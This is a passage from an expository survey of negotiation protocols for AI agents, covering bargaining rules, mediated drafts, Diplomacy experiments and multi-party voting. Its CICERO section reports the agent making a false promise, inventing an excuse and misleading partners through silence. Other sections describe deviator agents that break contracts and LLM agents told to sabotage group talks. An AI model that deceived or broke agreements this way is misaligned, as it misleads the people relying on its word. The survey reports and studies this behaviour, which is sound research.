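The agents found good contracts on average, but slowly. Some deals, mostly among the baseline models, lost one side money. Liang and Xu apply the discount factors from the prompts and calculate that the agents captured 66.2% of the available value, compared with 96.4% in theory. Nobody really lost money to the delays, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test. Discounting does change the ranking of the models, though. Qwen3-Max reached 98.7% efficiency without discounting, but it took 3.75 rounds on average and fell to 50.8% with discounting,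 behind every baseline model. The baseline Gemini-2.5-Flash needed only 2.45 rounds and had 79.3% efficiency with discounting.

The opening offers partly explain the delay. Sellers that went first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand and a poor fit for either. Buyers that went first matched demand much better, asking for an average of 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. But those negotiations took just as long because the agents kept haggling over the price.

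The more patient agent got the larger share, as theory predicts, but the splits were closer to even than predicted. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, theory gives the buyer about 13% of the value, but LLM buyers got 40.2%. With the discount factors reversed, theory gives the buyer about 91%, but they got 70.9%. Going first made little difference. Buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they didn't, although the prompts stated that the proposer gets the larger share. For the same discount factors, Rubinstein's formula, which assumes that both sides know the demand, predicts an average difference of about 8 percentage points.

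Removing the messages changed these overall results little. Agreements became slightly rarer, slower and less efficient, and the buyers' average share rose only from 53.5% to 54.8%. Individual models changed more. The share of the value won by GPT-4o-mini's buyers rose from 39.8% to 64.1%, while its efficiency fell from 84.6% to 74.7%. Qwen3-32B's efficiency fell from 96.1% to 85.7%. Flagship models lost less than one point of efficiency, so the messages seem to have helped mainly the weaker models. Both versions used structured offers and an explicit acceptance, so the experiment measures the value of adding messages to a structured protocol, not how such a protocol compares with free discussion.

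Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with no mention of discounting. These agents took 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 for agents that both had a discount factor of 0.9, and reached practically the same efficiency. Telling LLM agents that delay reduces their payoffs therefore speeds them up a little, but far less than theory predicts.

Another of their analyses shows why a protocol shouldn't rely on an agent's stated patience, which owners would have a reason to exaggerate if they could announce any number. The analysis changed the discount factor in one agent's prompt, which the opponent also saw, but calculated payoffs from a fixed real cost of delay. When the seller's real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most with 0.9 in the prompt.

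### Making somebody concede

Alternating offers don't force either agent to move from its opening position, but the *monotonic concession protocol* puts pressure on both to concede. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) gives the two-agent rules, following Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin. Both agents propose a deal at the same time. In each later round, an agent must either propose something better for the other agent or repeat its last proposal. They agree when one of them likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If both do, a coin toss picks the deal. If both refuse to concede in the same round, the talks end with no deal.

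With a finite number of possible deals, the protocol always ends, because an agent can improve its offer only so many times. The rules don't say who should concede, however. Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist, proposed in 1930 that it should be the agent with more to lose from a breakdown. Endriss gives the measure for the case where no deal is worth zero to both. An agent's *risk limit* is

(value of its own proposal − value to it of the other's proposal) / value of its own proposal

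An agent's risk limit is what it would lose by accepting the other agent's offer, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the lower risk limit concedes, and both concede if the limits are equal.

Two agents are dividing 100 units of A and 100 of B. Agent 1 values A at 2 a unit and B at 1, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. Agent 1 proposes to keep all of A and 40 units of B. Agent 2 counters by offering 70 units of A and none of B to agent 1.

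| Proposal | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's | 240 | 120 | 28,800 |
| Agent 2's | 140 | 230 | 32,200 |

Agent 1's risk limit is (240 − 140)/240 = 0.417, and agent 2's is (230 − 120)/230 = 0.478. Agent 1 therefore concedes.

Agent 1 should concede just enough that agent 2 has to move next. Asking for 30 units of B instead of 40 would make the risk limits equal, so agent 1 asks for 29. The values are now 229 and 142, and agent 2's risk limit is slightly lower. If the agents deal in whole units and always concede as little as the rule allows, they take turns conceding until, after 31 concessions, both propose the full trade, worth 200 to each.

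The agents end up at the Nash solution because the agent with the lower risk limit is always the one whose proposal has the lower product of values, as the table shows for the first step. Each concession has to raise that product above the product of the other agent's proposal, which moves the agents towards the Nash solution.

An agent can still gain by cheating at the end. If both agents have the same risk limit one step before agreement, both are supposed to concede, but an agent that stands firm while the other concedes gets a better deal. Having the agents choose at random whether to concede can remove this temptation, but then both will sometimes stand firm and lose the deal. Endriss points to a simpler alternative, the *one-step protocol*, in which each agent submits one proposal and the proposal with the higher product of the two agents' values becomes the deal. An agent does best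 by proposing the deal it likes most among those with the highest possible product. In the example, both would propose the full trade straight away.

Both protocols need information that agents often lack. An agent, or the software enforcing the rule, has to know the other side's values to check that a new proposal is better for that side. Endriss also considers a version in which a concession only has to be worse for the agent making it. An agent can judge that for itself, but its concession may do the other side little good. In the example, agent 1 loses 20 points whether it gives up 10 units of A or 20 units of B, but agent 2 gains only 10 points from the units of A, compared with 40 from the units of B.

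Many negotiating programs base their concessions on elapsed time instead of risk limits. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) discusses a taxonomy by Faratin and colleagues that contains the usual formula, *t*^(1/β), where *t* is the fraction of the time that has passed. The result is the fraction of the distance the agent has moved from its opening offer towards its limit. Suppose a buyer opens at $7 a unit and can pay up to $9. Halfway through, it offers $7.50 if β = 0.5, saving most of its concession for the end, and $8.41 if β = 2.

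The formula can break the monotonic rule if prices move during the talks. If the buyer's limit dropped to $8 at that moment, the second version would offer $7.71 and take back part of its concession. The freight study presents a method that keeps offers from moving backwards however the limit and β change. However, the study also cites work by Winoto in which fully rational agents created more value when they could make non-monotonic offers, though the advantage shrank as the agents became less rational.

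### Offering a choice

When a deal has several issues, how the agents combine them affects what they can gain. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) points out that agents which settle each issue independently can't trade one off against another. In the two-good example, the Nash solution for A alone gives each agent 50 units, and so does the solution for B. Two separate negotiations, each reasonable on its own, therefore produce the even split, when a single negotiation over both goods could have led to the full trade.

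To find that trade, though, the agents have to learn who prefers what without revealing too much. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator's Dilemma* recommends sending several complete offers that are worth the same to the sender and letting the other side choose. Agent 1 could offer these three:

| Offer | Agent 1 gets | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 of A, 20 of B | 220 | 160 |
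| Y | 80 of A, 60 of B | 220 | 100 |
| Z | 60 of A, 100 of B | 220 | 40 |

Even if agent 2 finds all the offers too greedy, it can answer that X is the closest to acceptable. Agent 1 then knows to ask for A and give up B. It can improve X for agent 2 in the next round without agent 2 having to reveal its values or its threshold.

The offers can reveal the sender's relative preferences. If agent 2 believes that the offers are equally good for agent 1, it can infer that agent 1 would swap 20 units of A for 40 of B, and so values a unit of A twice as much as a unit of B. Agent 1's threshold stays private, which is probably more important when the agents divide the gains. Agent 1 could lie by including offers that it doesn't value equally, but it would risk having to honour the worst of them.

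*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compared making several equivalent offers at once with making a single package offer, in six experiments with people. A choice of first offers improved both the economic results and the relationship between the parties. The information these offers reveal would probably help LLM agents too, but the effect on the relationship may not carry over.

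Making equivalent offers requires a way to compare issues such as salary and vacation days. Medvec and Galinsky's *Putting More on the Table* recommends a scoring system for this. An LLM agent's owner could supply the scores, and ordinary code could check that the offers are equivalent. The message format should also give each option its own ID, and an acceptance must name exactly one.

### Revising a single draft

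Agents can also respond to a mediator's drafts instead of making offers themselves. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulates this with two simple programs and a contract of 100 clauses, each either in or out. That allows about 10³⁰ contracts, too many to search one by one. The mediator starts with a random contract, and both agents vote on it. The mediator then adds or removes one clause at random and calls another vote. If both agents accept, the new version becomes the draft. Otherwise, the mediator goes back to the last version both accepted and tries another change.

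The agents revised a draft contract one change at a time, accepting only changes that improved it for both. They reached 98% of the highest possible total value when the value of each clause didn't depend on the others. When pairs of clauses affected each other's value, they reached only about 87%, because they got stuck on a mediocre draft that no single change would improve for both. Much better contracts existed, but they differed from that draft by several changes.

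The agents could get past this by accepting slightly worse drafts, often at first and less often as the talks went on, a technique called *simulated annealing*. When both agents used it, the total rose to 98% and each got 84% of its own best possible result, up from about 73%. But when one agent used it and the other refused any worse draft, the first got 51% and the second got 99%. Refusing was the better choice whatever the other agent did, so self-interested agents would both refuse and each get about 73% instead of 84%.

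Klein and colleagues solved this by having the mediator do the annealing. The mediator sometimes pursues a draft that an agent has rejected, so the agents never have to vote against their own interests. Each agent also marks its vote as strong or weak, and a strong acceptance overrides a weak rejection. With both changes, the total value reached about 99% of the maximum.

The two-good example shows why it helps to let agents vote strongly or weakly. Suppose the draft is an even split and the mediator suggests moving 10 units of A to agent 1. Agent 1 gains 20 points and agent 2 loses 10. With simple votes the change fails, as would any other change to only one good, so the draft never improves. With strong and weak votes, agent 1's strong acceptance outweighs agent 2's weak rejection. The mediator can then move 10 units of B to agent 2 in the same way, which leaves both agents 10 points better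 off than at the start. Repeating this leads to the full trade, and neither agent has to state its values as numbers.

It also gives agents a reason to call every vote strong. In the simulation, an agent that exaggerated against an honest one got 93% of its best result, while the honest one got 66%. Limiting the number of strong votes didn't help, because exaggerators could save theirs until the end. Exaggerating stopped helping when the protocol kept a running count of how often each agent got its way over the other's objection and never let the counts differ by more than three. An exaggerator then used up its wins on changes it hardly cared about, so it did better by voting honestly.

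A mediator can also ask more precise questions. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), it asks agents to submit bids or compare two possible deals, then uses their answers to search for a Pareto-efficient deal. The agents don't have to reveal all their preferences at the start, whereas they would in an auction that computes the best allocation in one step. But the mediator learns more with each answer, so both owners have to trust it to keep that information private and not to favour one side.

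### Choosing an exchange rule

If both agents' values are known, there is little reason to haggle. The one-step protocol reaches the Nash solution with one message from each agent, while Zeuthen's rule took 31 concessions in the example. But if the agents report their own values, they can gain by lying under either rule, so a bargaining rule that doesn't require values is safer.

Alternating offers are usually enough when two agents negotiate a single issue, such as price, and their limits are hidden. They have no other issue to trade against it, and no two prices are worth the same to the sender, so it can't make equivalent offers. With a handful of issues, agents should make offers on the whole package and include alternatives of equal value to the sender, at least in the early rounds. A single mediated draft makes more sense for dozens of clauses that affect each other, when it is hard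 for an agent to find even its own ideal contract. Both sides must trust the mediator, which may be difficult to arrange between competing companies.

Alternating offers need little extra pressure when delay already hurts both sides, as with perishable goods. If delay is harmless, the designer has to add pressure, and every method has drawbacks. A 10% chance of breakdown after each rejection would have little effect on agents that settle in the first round, but LLM agents that took three rounds, the average in the supply-chain study, would lose the deal about 19% of the time. Banning repeated offers is gentler, but it does little on its own when there are many possible deals. Two agents dividing 100 units each of A and B have 10,201 possible whole-unit deals, so they would still need a deadline.

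## Choosing joint moves before acting: the Diplomacy experiments

When agents act simultaneously, they can't wait to see what the others do, so they have to agree on a joint plan beforehand. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested two protocols for reaching such agreements in the board game Diplomacy. Their agents were neural networks trained to play the game, not language models, and they exchanged formal contracts because they could not write English. The experiments still matter for LLM agents because they pit agents that can agree on joint moves against otherwise identical agents that can't, over thousands of games, and then remove the guarantee that agents will keep their agreements.

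### Contracts as restrictions on moves

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on an old map of Europe. A player wins by controlling a majority of the provinces marked as supply centers. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, write secret orders for all their units, and reveal the orders simultaneously. The rules do not require players to keep their agreements.

Players need each other because units of equal strength block one another. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a unit in Burgundy and a rival's unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. If a unit in Picardy supports the Burgundy unit, the Burgundy unit gets in. Another player can provide this support, but must do so on the same turn as the attack.

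Kramár and colleagues define a contract as a pair of restrictions, one on each party's moves in the coming turn. If *A*₁ is the set of all moves open to player 1, the contract names a smaller set *R*₁ from which player 1 must choose, and a set *R*₂ for player 2. In one of their examples, Red's unit in Ruhr may not enter Burgundy and its unit in Piedmont must go to Marseilles, while Green's unit in Brest must go to Gascony. Both players can order their other units as they like. A stricter contract can limit each player to a single move. Detecting a breach only requires checking whether each player's move is in that player's set.

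### Two ways to reach a contract

The *Mutual Proposal protocol* allows only one possible contract between each pair of players:

1. The rules fix the contract in advance. In the experiments it was always peace, which forbids each player to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold the other's supply centers, or to help anyone else do so.
2. Each player decides, for each of the other six, whether to propose the contract.
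3. If both players in a pair propose it, they have an agreement. Otherwise, neither is restricted.

A player can be at peace with several others at once and must then obey all the restrictions. Players cannot negotiate the terms of peace.

In the *Propose-Choose protocol*, players write their own contracts. In the experiments, each contract specified what every unit of both players would do in the next turn.

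1. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others.
2. Each player chooses one contract from all those it sent or received.
3. Two players have an agreement only if they chose the same contract.

A player could have 12 contracts to choose from, six sent and six received, and can enter only one. Greedy proposals are therefore risky, because the recipient probably has a better offer from another player. This competition restrains players' demands, as counteroffers do in alternating-offers bargaining. Kramár and colleagues also let a player signal that it would accept either its own proposal to a partner or the partner's proposal to it. If both players signal this but prefer different contracts, the protocol picks one of the two at random.

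### Estimating what a contract is worth

The seven players' orders can combine in 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal ways in a single turn, too many for any agent to check, so the agents consider only a sample. One neural network suggests plausible moves for every player, and another estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Both networks first learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards moves that lead to wins.

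To evaluate a peace contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times without the contract. It then repeats the simulations, replacing any move that would break the peace with a permitted one. The other five players make the same moves in both sets of simulations, which reduces the influence of luck. If the agent's average chance of winning is higher with the contract, it proposes peace.

In Propose-Choose, the agent samples moves for itself and its potential partner, and keeps those that score well on a weighted mix of both players' prospects. It then simulates every pairing of its own shortlisted moves with the partner's. It proposes the contract with the highest Nash product, which is the product of the two players' gains over having no deal.

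Suppose Red is considering three plans with Green. Without a deal, Red has a 20% chance of winning and Green has 10%. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Plan | Red's chance | Green's chance | Nash product | Nash product if Green could get 14% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Green supports Red's attack on a rival | 32% | 11% | 12 × 1 = 12 | ruled out |
| B: each supports one attack by the other | 26% | 15% | 6 × 5 = 30 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
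| C: Red supports Green's attack on a rival | 23% | 17% | 3 × 7 = 21 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Plan A gives the two players the highest combined chance, but Green gains so little that it would probably choose another partner's contract. Red therefore proposes plan B.

The last column covers the case where Green could make a deal with Blue instead. The agents account for such alternatives by simulating the negotiations. They estimate which contract each pair would sign, raise each player's no-deal value to what it could get from its best alternative partner, and repeat. If this raises Green's no-deal value to 14%, Red should offer plan C.

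A small error in Red's simulation can also change which plan it proposes. Suppose Green has no alternative, and the simulation puts Green's chance under plan B at 13% instead of 15%. The product for B then falls to 18, and Red proposes C.

### Negotiators against silent agents

Kramár and colleagues ran seven-player games with one to six negotiating agents and silent agents in the remaining seats. Both kinds used the same networks to choose their moves, and at this stage the negotiators always kept their contracts. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents with Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators available as partners.

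Agents using Propose-Choose could agree on complete joint plans, whereas those using Mutual Proposal could agree only to peace, so the gap between the protocols doesn't show that Propose-Choose has better rules. Kramár and colleagues note that another type of contract might do better under Mutual Proposal. Because a game of Diplomacy has at most one winner, the negotiators' extra wins came at the expense of the players who didn't negotiate. The experiment therefore shows that joint planning helps its participants against outsiders, but it can't show whether a whole group becomes better off, which the efficiency ratio would measure.

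### Agents that break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that negotiated in the same way but could break their contracts. A *Simple Deviator* chooses its moves as if it had never signed a contract. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes that its partner will comply, and breaks the contract if its best move overall looks even slightly better than its best move under the contract. Simple Deviators clearly outperformed honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

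Two kinds of defensive agent respond to a breach for the rest of the game. *Binary Negotiators* refuse any further contracts with the offender. *Sanctioning Agents* also try to make it lose. They stop maximizing their own chance of winning and instead maximize

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning

with α set to 1. An attack that costs the Sanctioning Agent one percentage point but costs the offender three is now worth making.

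Refusing further contracts greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Sanctions worked better, and when most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. Neither defense hurts honest negotiators when they play each other, since it starts only after a breach.

The Conditional Deviator is a fairly easy opponent, however, because it gives itself away early for tiny gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is low enough. They tried many combinations of the two thresholds, with one Learned Deviator facing six Sanctioning Agents in more than 40,000 games for each combination. These are the results for the best thresholds:

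| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions thus made almost all agreements reliable, but the exceptions came when they mattered most. Seven equally matched players would each win about 14% of games, but the Learned Deviator won more than half the games in which it broke a contract. This is partly a selection effect, because it waited to break contracts until the other players were too weak to respond. Still, the 99.8% average does not reflect how much an agent can lose when its partner breaks their largest deal.

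Punishment also disadvantages the punisher. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to stable, but not fully so, because its members could gain by breaking contracts themselves or by leaving the punishment to others. They suggest repeated games against the same opponents, or reputation systems, as further deterrents.

Diplomacy makes it unusually easy to punish broken agreements. All orders become public at the end of the turn, so a breach is obvious, and the victim usually has many turns left in which to retaliate. A buyer's agent that will never deal with a supplier again has no later rounds in which to do so.

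### CICERO and the dispute about its honesty

CICERO, an agent developed by Meta, played Diplomacy in ordinary English against people who had no specific warning that a program was in their game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a small language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, with a separate planning program. CICERO negotiated as follows:

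1. The planner predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It selects an *intent*, which consists of the moves CICERO plans to make and the moves it wants its partner to make. The partner's moves must be plausible for that player.
3. The language model writes several messages that fit the intent.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would reduce CICERO's expected result.
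5. The planner recalculates after every message sent or received. When time runs out, CICERO plays its latest plan.

An intent resembles a Propose-Choose contract, but it is internal to CICERO. The partner sees only the written messages, and the conversation has no formal acceptance step that would make the plan binding.

Over 40 games, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Its conversation may have contributed little to this. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of CICERO in which three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful kind, messages only about moves, gained an estimated 0.2 supply centers over random messages from old games, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Kramár and colleagues' negotiators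 benefited far more from their contracts. Those contracts were binding, unlike CICERO's messages, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to this.

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read its game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend that area. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, since the agreement with Germany came first. On another occasion, after a ten-minute outage, CICERO told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

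Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often players broke promises in 24 games where the people knew a program was playing. Their software compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. It flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people as broken commitments, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half of the flags in a sample were correct, and the software missed vaguer promises, such as an offer of an alliance. The rates are therefore rough, but they don't suggest that CICERO broke specific promises more often than people did.

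The human players, however, marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. This isn't good evidence that CICERO lied more, because the players were poor at detecting lies. They spotted five of the 45 messages to each other that the senders had marked as lies.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, gives an account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that may explain some of the distrust. He says CICERO generally didn't lie about its plans. But when it intended to attack a partner, the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its position, so it stopped writing. On the next turn, it often apologized for not having seen the partner's message in time, and the partner often forgave it.

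The evidence fits an agent that usually told the truth about its next moves but could still mislead people through silence, false excuses and, at least in the North Sea case, a false promise. The low rate of broken commitments is compatible with the transcripts, which are too few to establish a rate. The design required each message to match CICERO's plan when it was sent, but allowed CICERO to change the plan afterwards without telling anyone. A protocol could require an agent to announce any change to moves it has agreed to, although this requirement would need enforcement.

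### Joint moves by LLM agents

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gave models a description of the board and a list of legal moves, and let them exchange messages before each turn. The game software still rejected 6–14% of the models' orders. An LLM agent can therefore break a promise of support by accident, because its order was invalid, as well as for other reasons.

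In their main test, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a weaker model. When they could negotiate, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did about equally well, both averaging about 41 points. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

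Weak tactics may limit these models more than weak negotiation does. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote Devstral-Small's prompt to require attacks, the model won 9 games out of 10, up from 3.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence that negotiation helps LLM agents choose their moves. The researchers designed a simpler conquest game, based on Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Players negotiate in private chats of up to eight messages, and no rule enforces their agreements. The agents, which ran on models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, won 22.2% of games under normal conditions. An agent that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3%, and one told to deal with a single partner won 16.7%. As in the experiments with silent Diplomacy agents, the rivals of the agent that couldn't negotiate could still coordinate with each other, which may account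 for some of its losses.

LLM agents could use either of Kramár and colleagues' protocols, since the rules don't depend on how an agent makes its choices, but valuing the contracts would be much harder. The Diplomacy agents could compute exactly what any set of orders would do, and had a trained network to judge the resulting position. They also used the same networks and all played to win, so each had a good estimate of what a plan was worth to its partner. An LLM agent arranging a shipment has to guess the other company's costs and priorities. A language model can estimate these, but as the choice between plans B and C showed, even a small error can lead to a different plan.

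Some tasks do allow a reliable simulation. For example, ordinary software can calculate whether a delivery schedule is feasible and what it costs each side, provided both sides supply accurate data. Where no such tool exists, a standard contract under Mutual Proposal is safer, because each agent only has to judge whether the contract would make it better off.

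## Reaching agreement among three or more agents

When two agents negotiate, either can block a deal by refusing it. In a larger group, the protocol must specify which refusals block a deal. It may require everyone's consent or only a majority's, and it may give some agents a veto. It must also specify who makes proposals and whether agents see each other's votes before casting their own. These choices arise whether the group is voting on a plan or on a contract that penalizes agents who break it.

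### Coalitions and the power to propose

Suppose three agents are dividing 100 points by majority vote. A and B agree to take 50 each, which leaves C with nothing. C then offers B 60 and keeps 40. A would now get nothing, so it offers C 50 and keeps 50. This can go on forever, because for any division, two of the agents could both get more by agreeing to a different division.

Rules about who proposes and when the talks end can stop the cycle, but they give power to the proposer. Suppose five agents must divide 100 points. Whenever a proposal fails, the protocol picks the next proposer at random. The total doesn't shrink with delay, but if the last round fails, everyone gets nothing. Before the last round, an agent that refuses an offer can expect 20 points on average, since all five agents have the same prospects. A rational proposer therefore gives 20 points to each agent whose vote it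 needs, and nothing to the others.

| Votes needed | Proposer keeps | Agents that get 20 | Agents that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

This is a simple case of legislative bargaining, which *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) traces to work by Baron and Ferejohn in 1989. When agents have different prospects, the proposer looks for the partners that would accept the least. An agent that expects to do well in later rounds would hold out for more, so the others may leave it out, whereas in bargaining between two agents a good alternative improves an agent's terms.

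To find the partners who will accept the least, a proposer must predict how the rest of the talks would go. If it is unsure, it may offer them more than necessary, or even make an offer that benefits everyone. LLM agents have good reason to be unsure when they can't see each other's payoffs.

### How many votes a deal should need

Suppose again there are five parties. The proposer accepts its own deal, and each of the other four independently accepts with probability 0.6. Under unanimity, a proposal passes with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. If four votes are enough, it also passes when exactly one party refuses, which adds 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4, or 34.6 percentage points.

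| Votes needed | Proposals that pass | If one non-proposer always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 82.1% | 64.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 47.5% | 21.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 13.0% | 0% |

One party that always refuses makes agreement impossible under unanimity. Agreement is still possible under the four-of-five rule, but the refuser uses up the one permitted rejection, so any one of the other three voters can block the deal by also refusing.

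Giving one of the non-proposers a veto under the four-of-five rule lowers the pass rate from 47.5% to 38.9%. Unanimity also gets much harder as groups grow. With ten parties and the same probabilities, only 1% of proposals would pass.

Real votes aren't independent, because a good proposal tends to appeal to everyone. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each voter accepts a good proposal with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but 33% of proposals now pass under unanimity and 52% under the four-of-five rule. Better proposals can therefore offset much of a voting rule's strictness.

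Under the four-of-five rule, four parties can impose a deal on the fifth. If a deal gives four parties 5 points each and takes 40 from the other, it can pass even though the group as a whole loses 20. Unanimity prevents this, but it also lets one party block a deal in which it would lose 1 point and the others would gain 100, or demand a large payment for its vote. Unanimity makes more sense when a bad deal could seriously harm one party, and a supermajority when the greater danger is that one party holds up the group.

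### Who proposes, and who sees the votes

A fixed proposer is the simplest arrangement, and it suits a project that one party will run and pay for. But the other parties can influence the terms only by persuading the proposer or threatening to vote no. Rotating the role lets every agent propose a deal, but that includes any agent that wants the talks to fail, which in a group of five would waste a fifth of the rounds.

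A mediator with no stake in the outcome seems to avoid both problems. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models a mediator that suggests compromises for agents to vote on. In the simplest version, each agent votes for any proposal that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is.

This still leaves the mediator a lot of power. Suppose five agents are setting a shared budget, currently zero, and their ideal amounts are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Under a four-of-five rule, a proposal of either 5 or 39 would pass. If the first proposal to pass ends the talks, the mediator's choice of which to propose affects the budget more than the votes do. A designer can reduce this power by having agents vote on several options at once. In a meeting-scheduling task in *MASBench* (2026), for example, five agents vote on a numbered list of time slots.

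If agents vote publicly one after another, the later voters know whether their votes will change the result. A saboteur can then look cooperative by voting for a deal that will fail anyway. Having all agents vote before seeing the other votes prevents this, but an honest agent may then not realize that its vote will decide the outcome.

The protocol must also specify when a vote is final. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), a study of agents solving problems together, the majority answer to one question changed from 17 to 13 as the agents kept revising their work. A deal could similarly lose its majority if agents could change their votes after it passed.

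If no proposal passes, the protocol may have a fallback other than no deal. The agents in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) have at most 15 turns, after which an authority decides any unresolved issues. An agent that expects the authority to take its side has little reason to compromise.

### Scorable games

Many experiments with groups of LLM agents build on a design from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023). The paper adapts a role-playing exercise from negotiation courses. Each party privately scores the options, so researchers can calculate what any deal is worth to each one. Group experiments are still difficult to run. A three-party allocation test by Albayaydh and Zhao had a success rate of only 4.2%.

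In the main game, six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project. One party proposes the project and another provides its budget, and both have a veto. A deal succeeds if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including those two, and about 55 of the 720 possible deals do.

The project's proposer opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns, in which they support earlier deals or suggest new ones, before the proposer makes a final offer. The software counts a party as accepting, without a vote, if the offer meets that party's threshold. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out that this gives the proposer much more power than the others, who can't even threaten to refuse.

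With the best prompt Abdelnabi and colleagues tried, GPT-4 reached a successful deal in 81% of games, but a deal acceptable to all six parties in only 33%. More than half of its successful deals therefore left one party below its threshold. García and colleagues found a larger gap with GPT-4o Mini, which succeeded in eight games out of ten but never satisfied all six parties. These are old models and small samples, but they show that agents can have a high agreement rate even when many of their deals are unacceptable to one of the parties.

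The game may also be a poor test of negotiation. When García and colleagues had the proposer choose a deal without hearing from anyone, it did about as well as the full group in many cases. The public description of the game names parties such as an environmental league, so the proposer can guess what they want.

A second replication, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026), found errors in the original scoring. The software lowered the proposer's threshold by 10 points in every game. If the final offer was unreadable, the software used the proposer's last readable one. Both errors could inflate the success rate. The replication also found that the ranking of models changed from one game to another, so the games don't support a general claim about which model negotiates best.

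Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did confirm one finding from Abdelnabi and colleagues, that instructing some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks makes outcomes worse for the group. An agent could sabotage the talks by, for example, isolating one party with deals that only that party would oppose.

### A saboteur in the group

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* turns the scorable games into a series, so that agents can learn whom to trust. In its framework, TASMAN, five parties negotiate over five issues. The parties take turns proposing, and a deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's. Agents cast real votes and see the others' votes only after the round. Each game lasts at most 15 rounds, so each party proposes at most three times.

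One party is a saboteur that has to pose as an ordinary negotiator. Its threshold is above 100, the highest possible score, so it always prefers no deal. Each game has between 7 and 10 deals that meet the thresholds of all four honest parties, who could approve any of them without the saboteur. In the main setting, two of the honest parties are instructed to press for more than their threshold, and two are more flexible. The same parties play 20 games in a row, and the researchers ran each series ten times.

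The table shows results for the main setting when agents had no information from earlier games. The second column is the share of agreements in which an honest party accepted a deal below its own threshold. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all games that ended in an agreement without this mistake.

| Model | Games ending in agreement | Agreements below a party's threshold | Games with a sound agreement |
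|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
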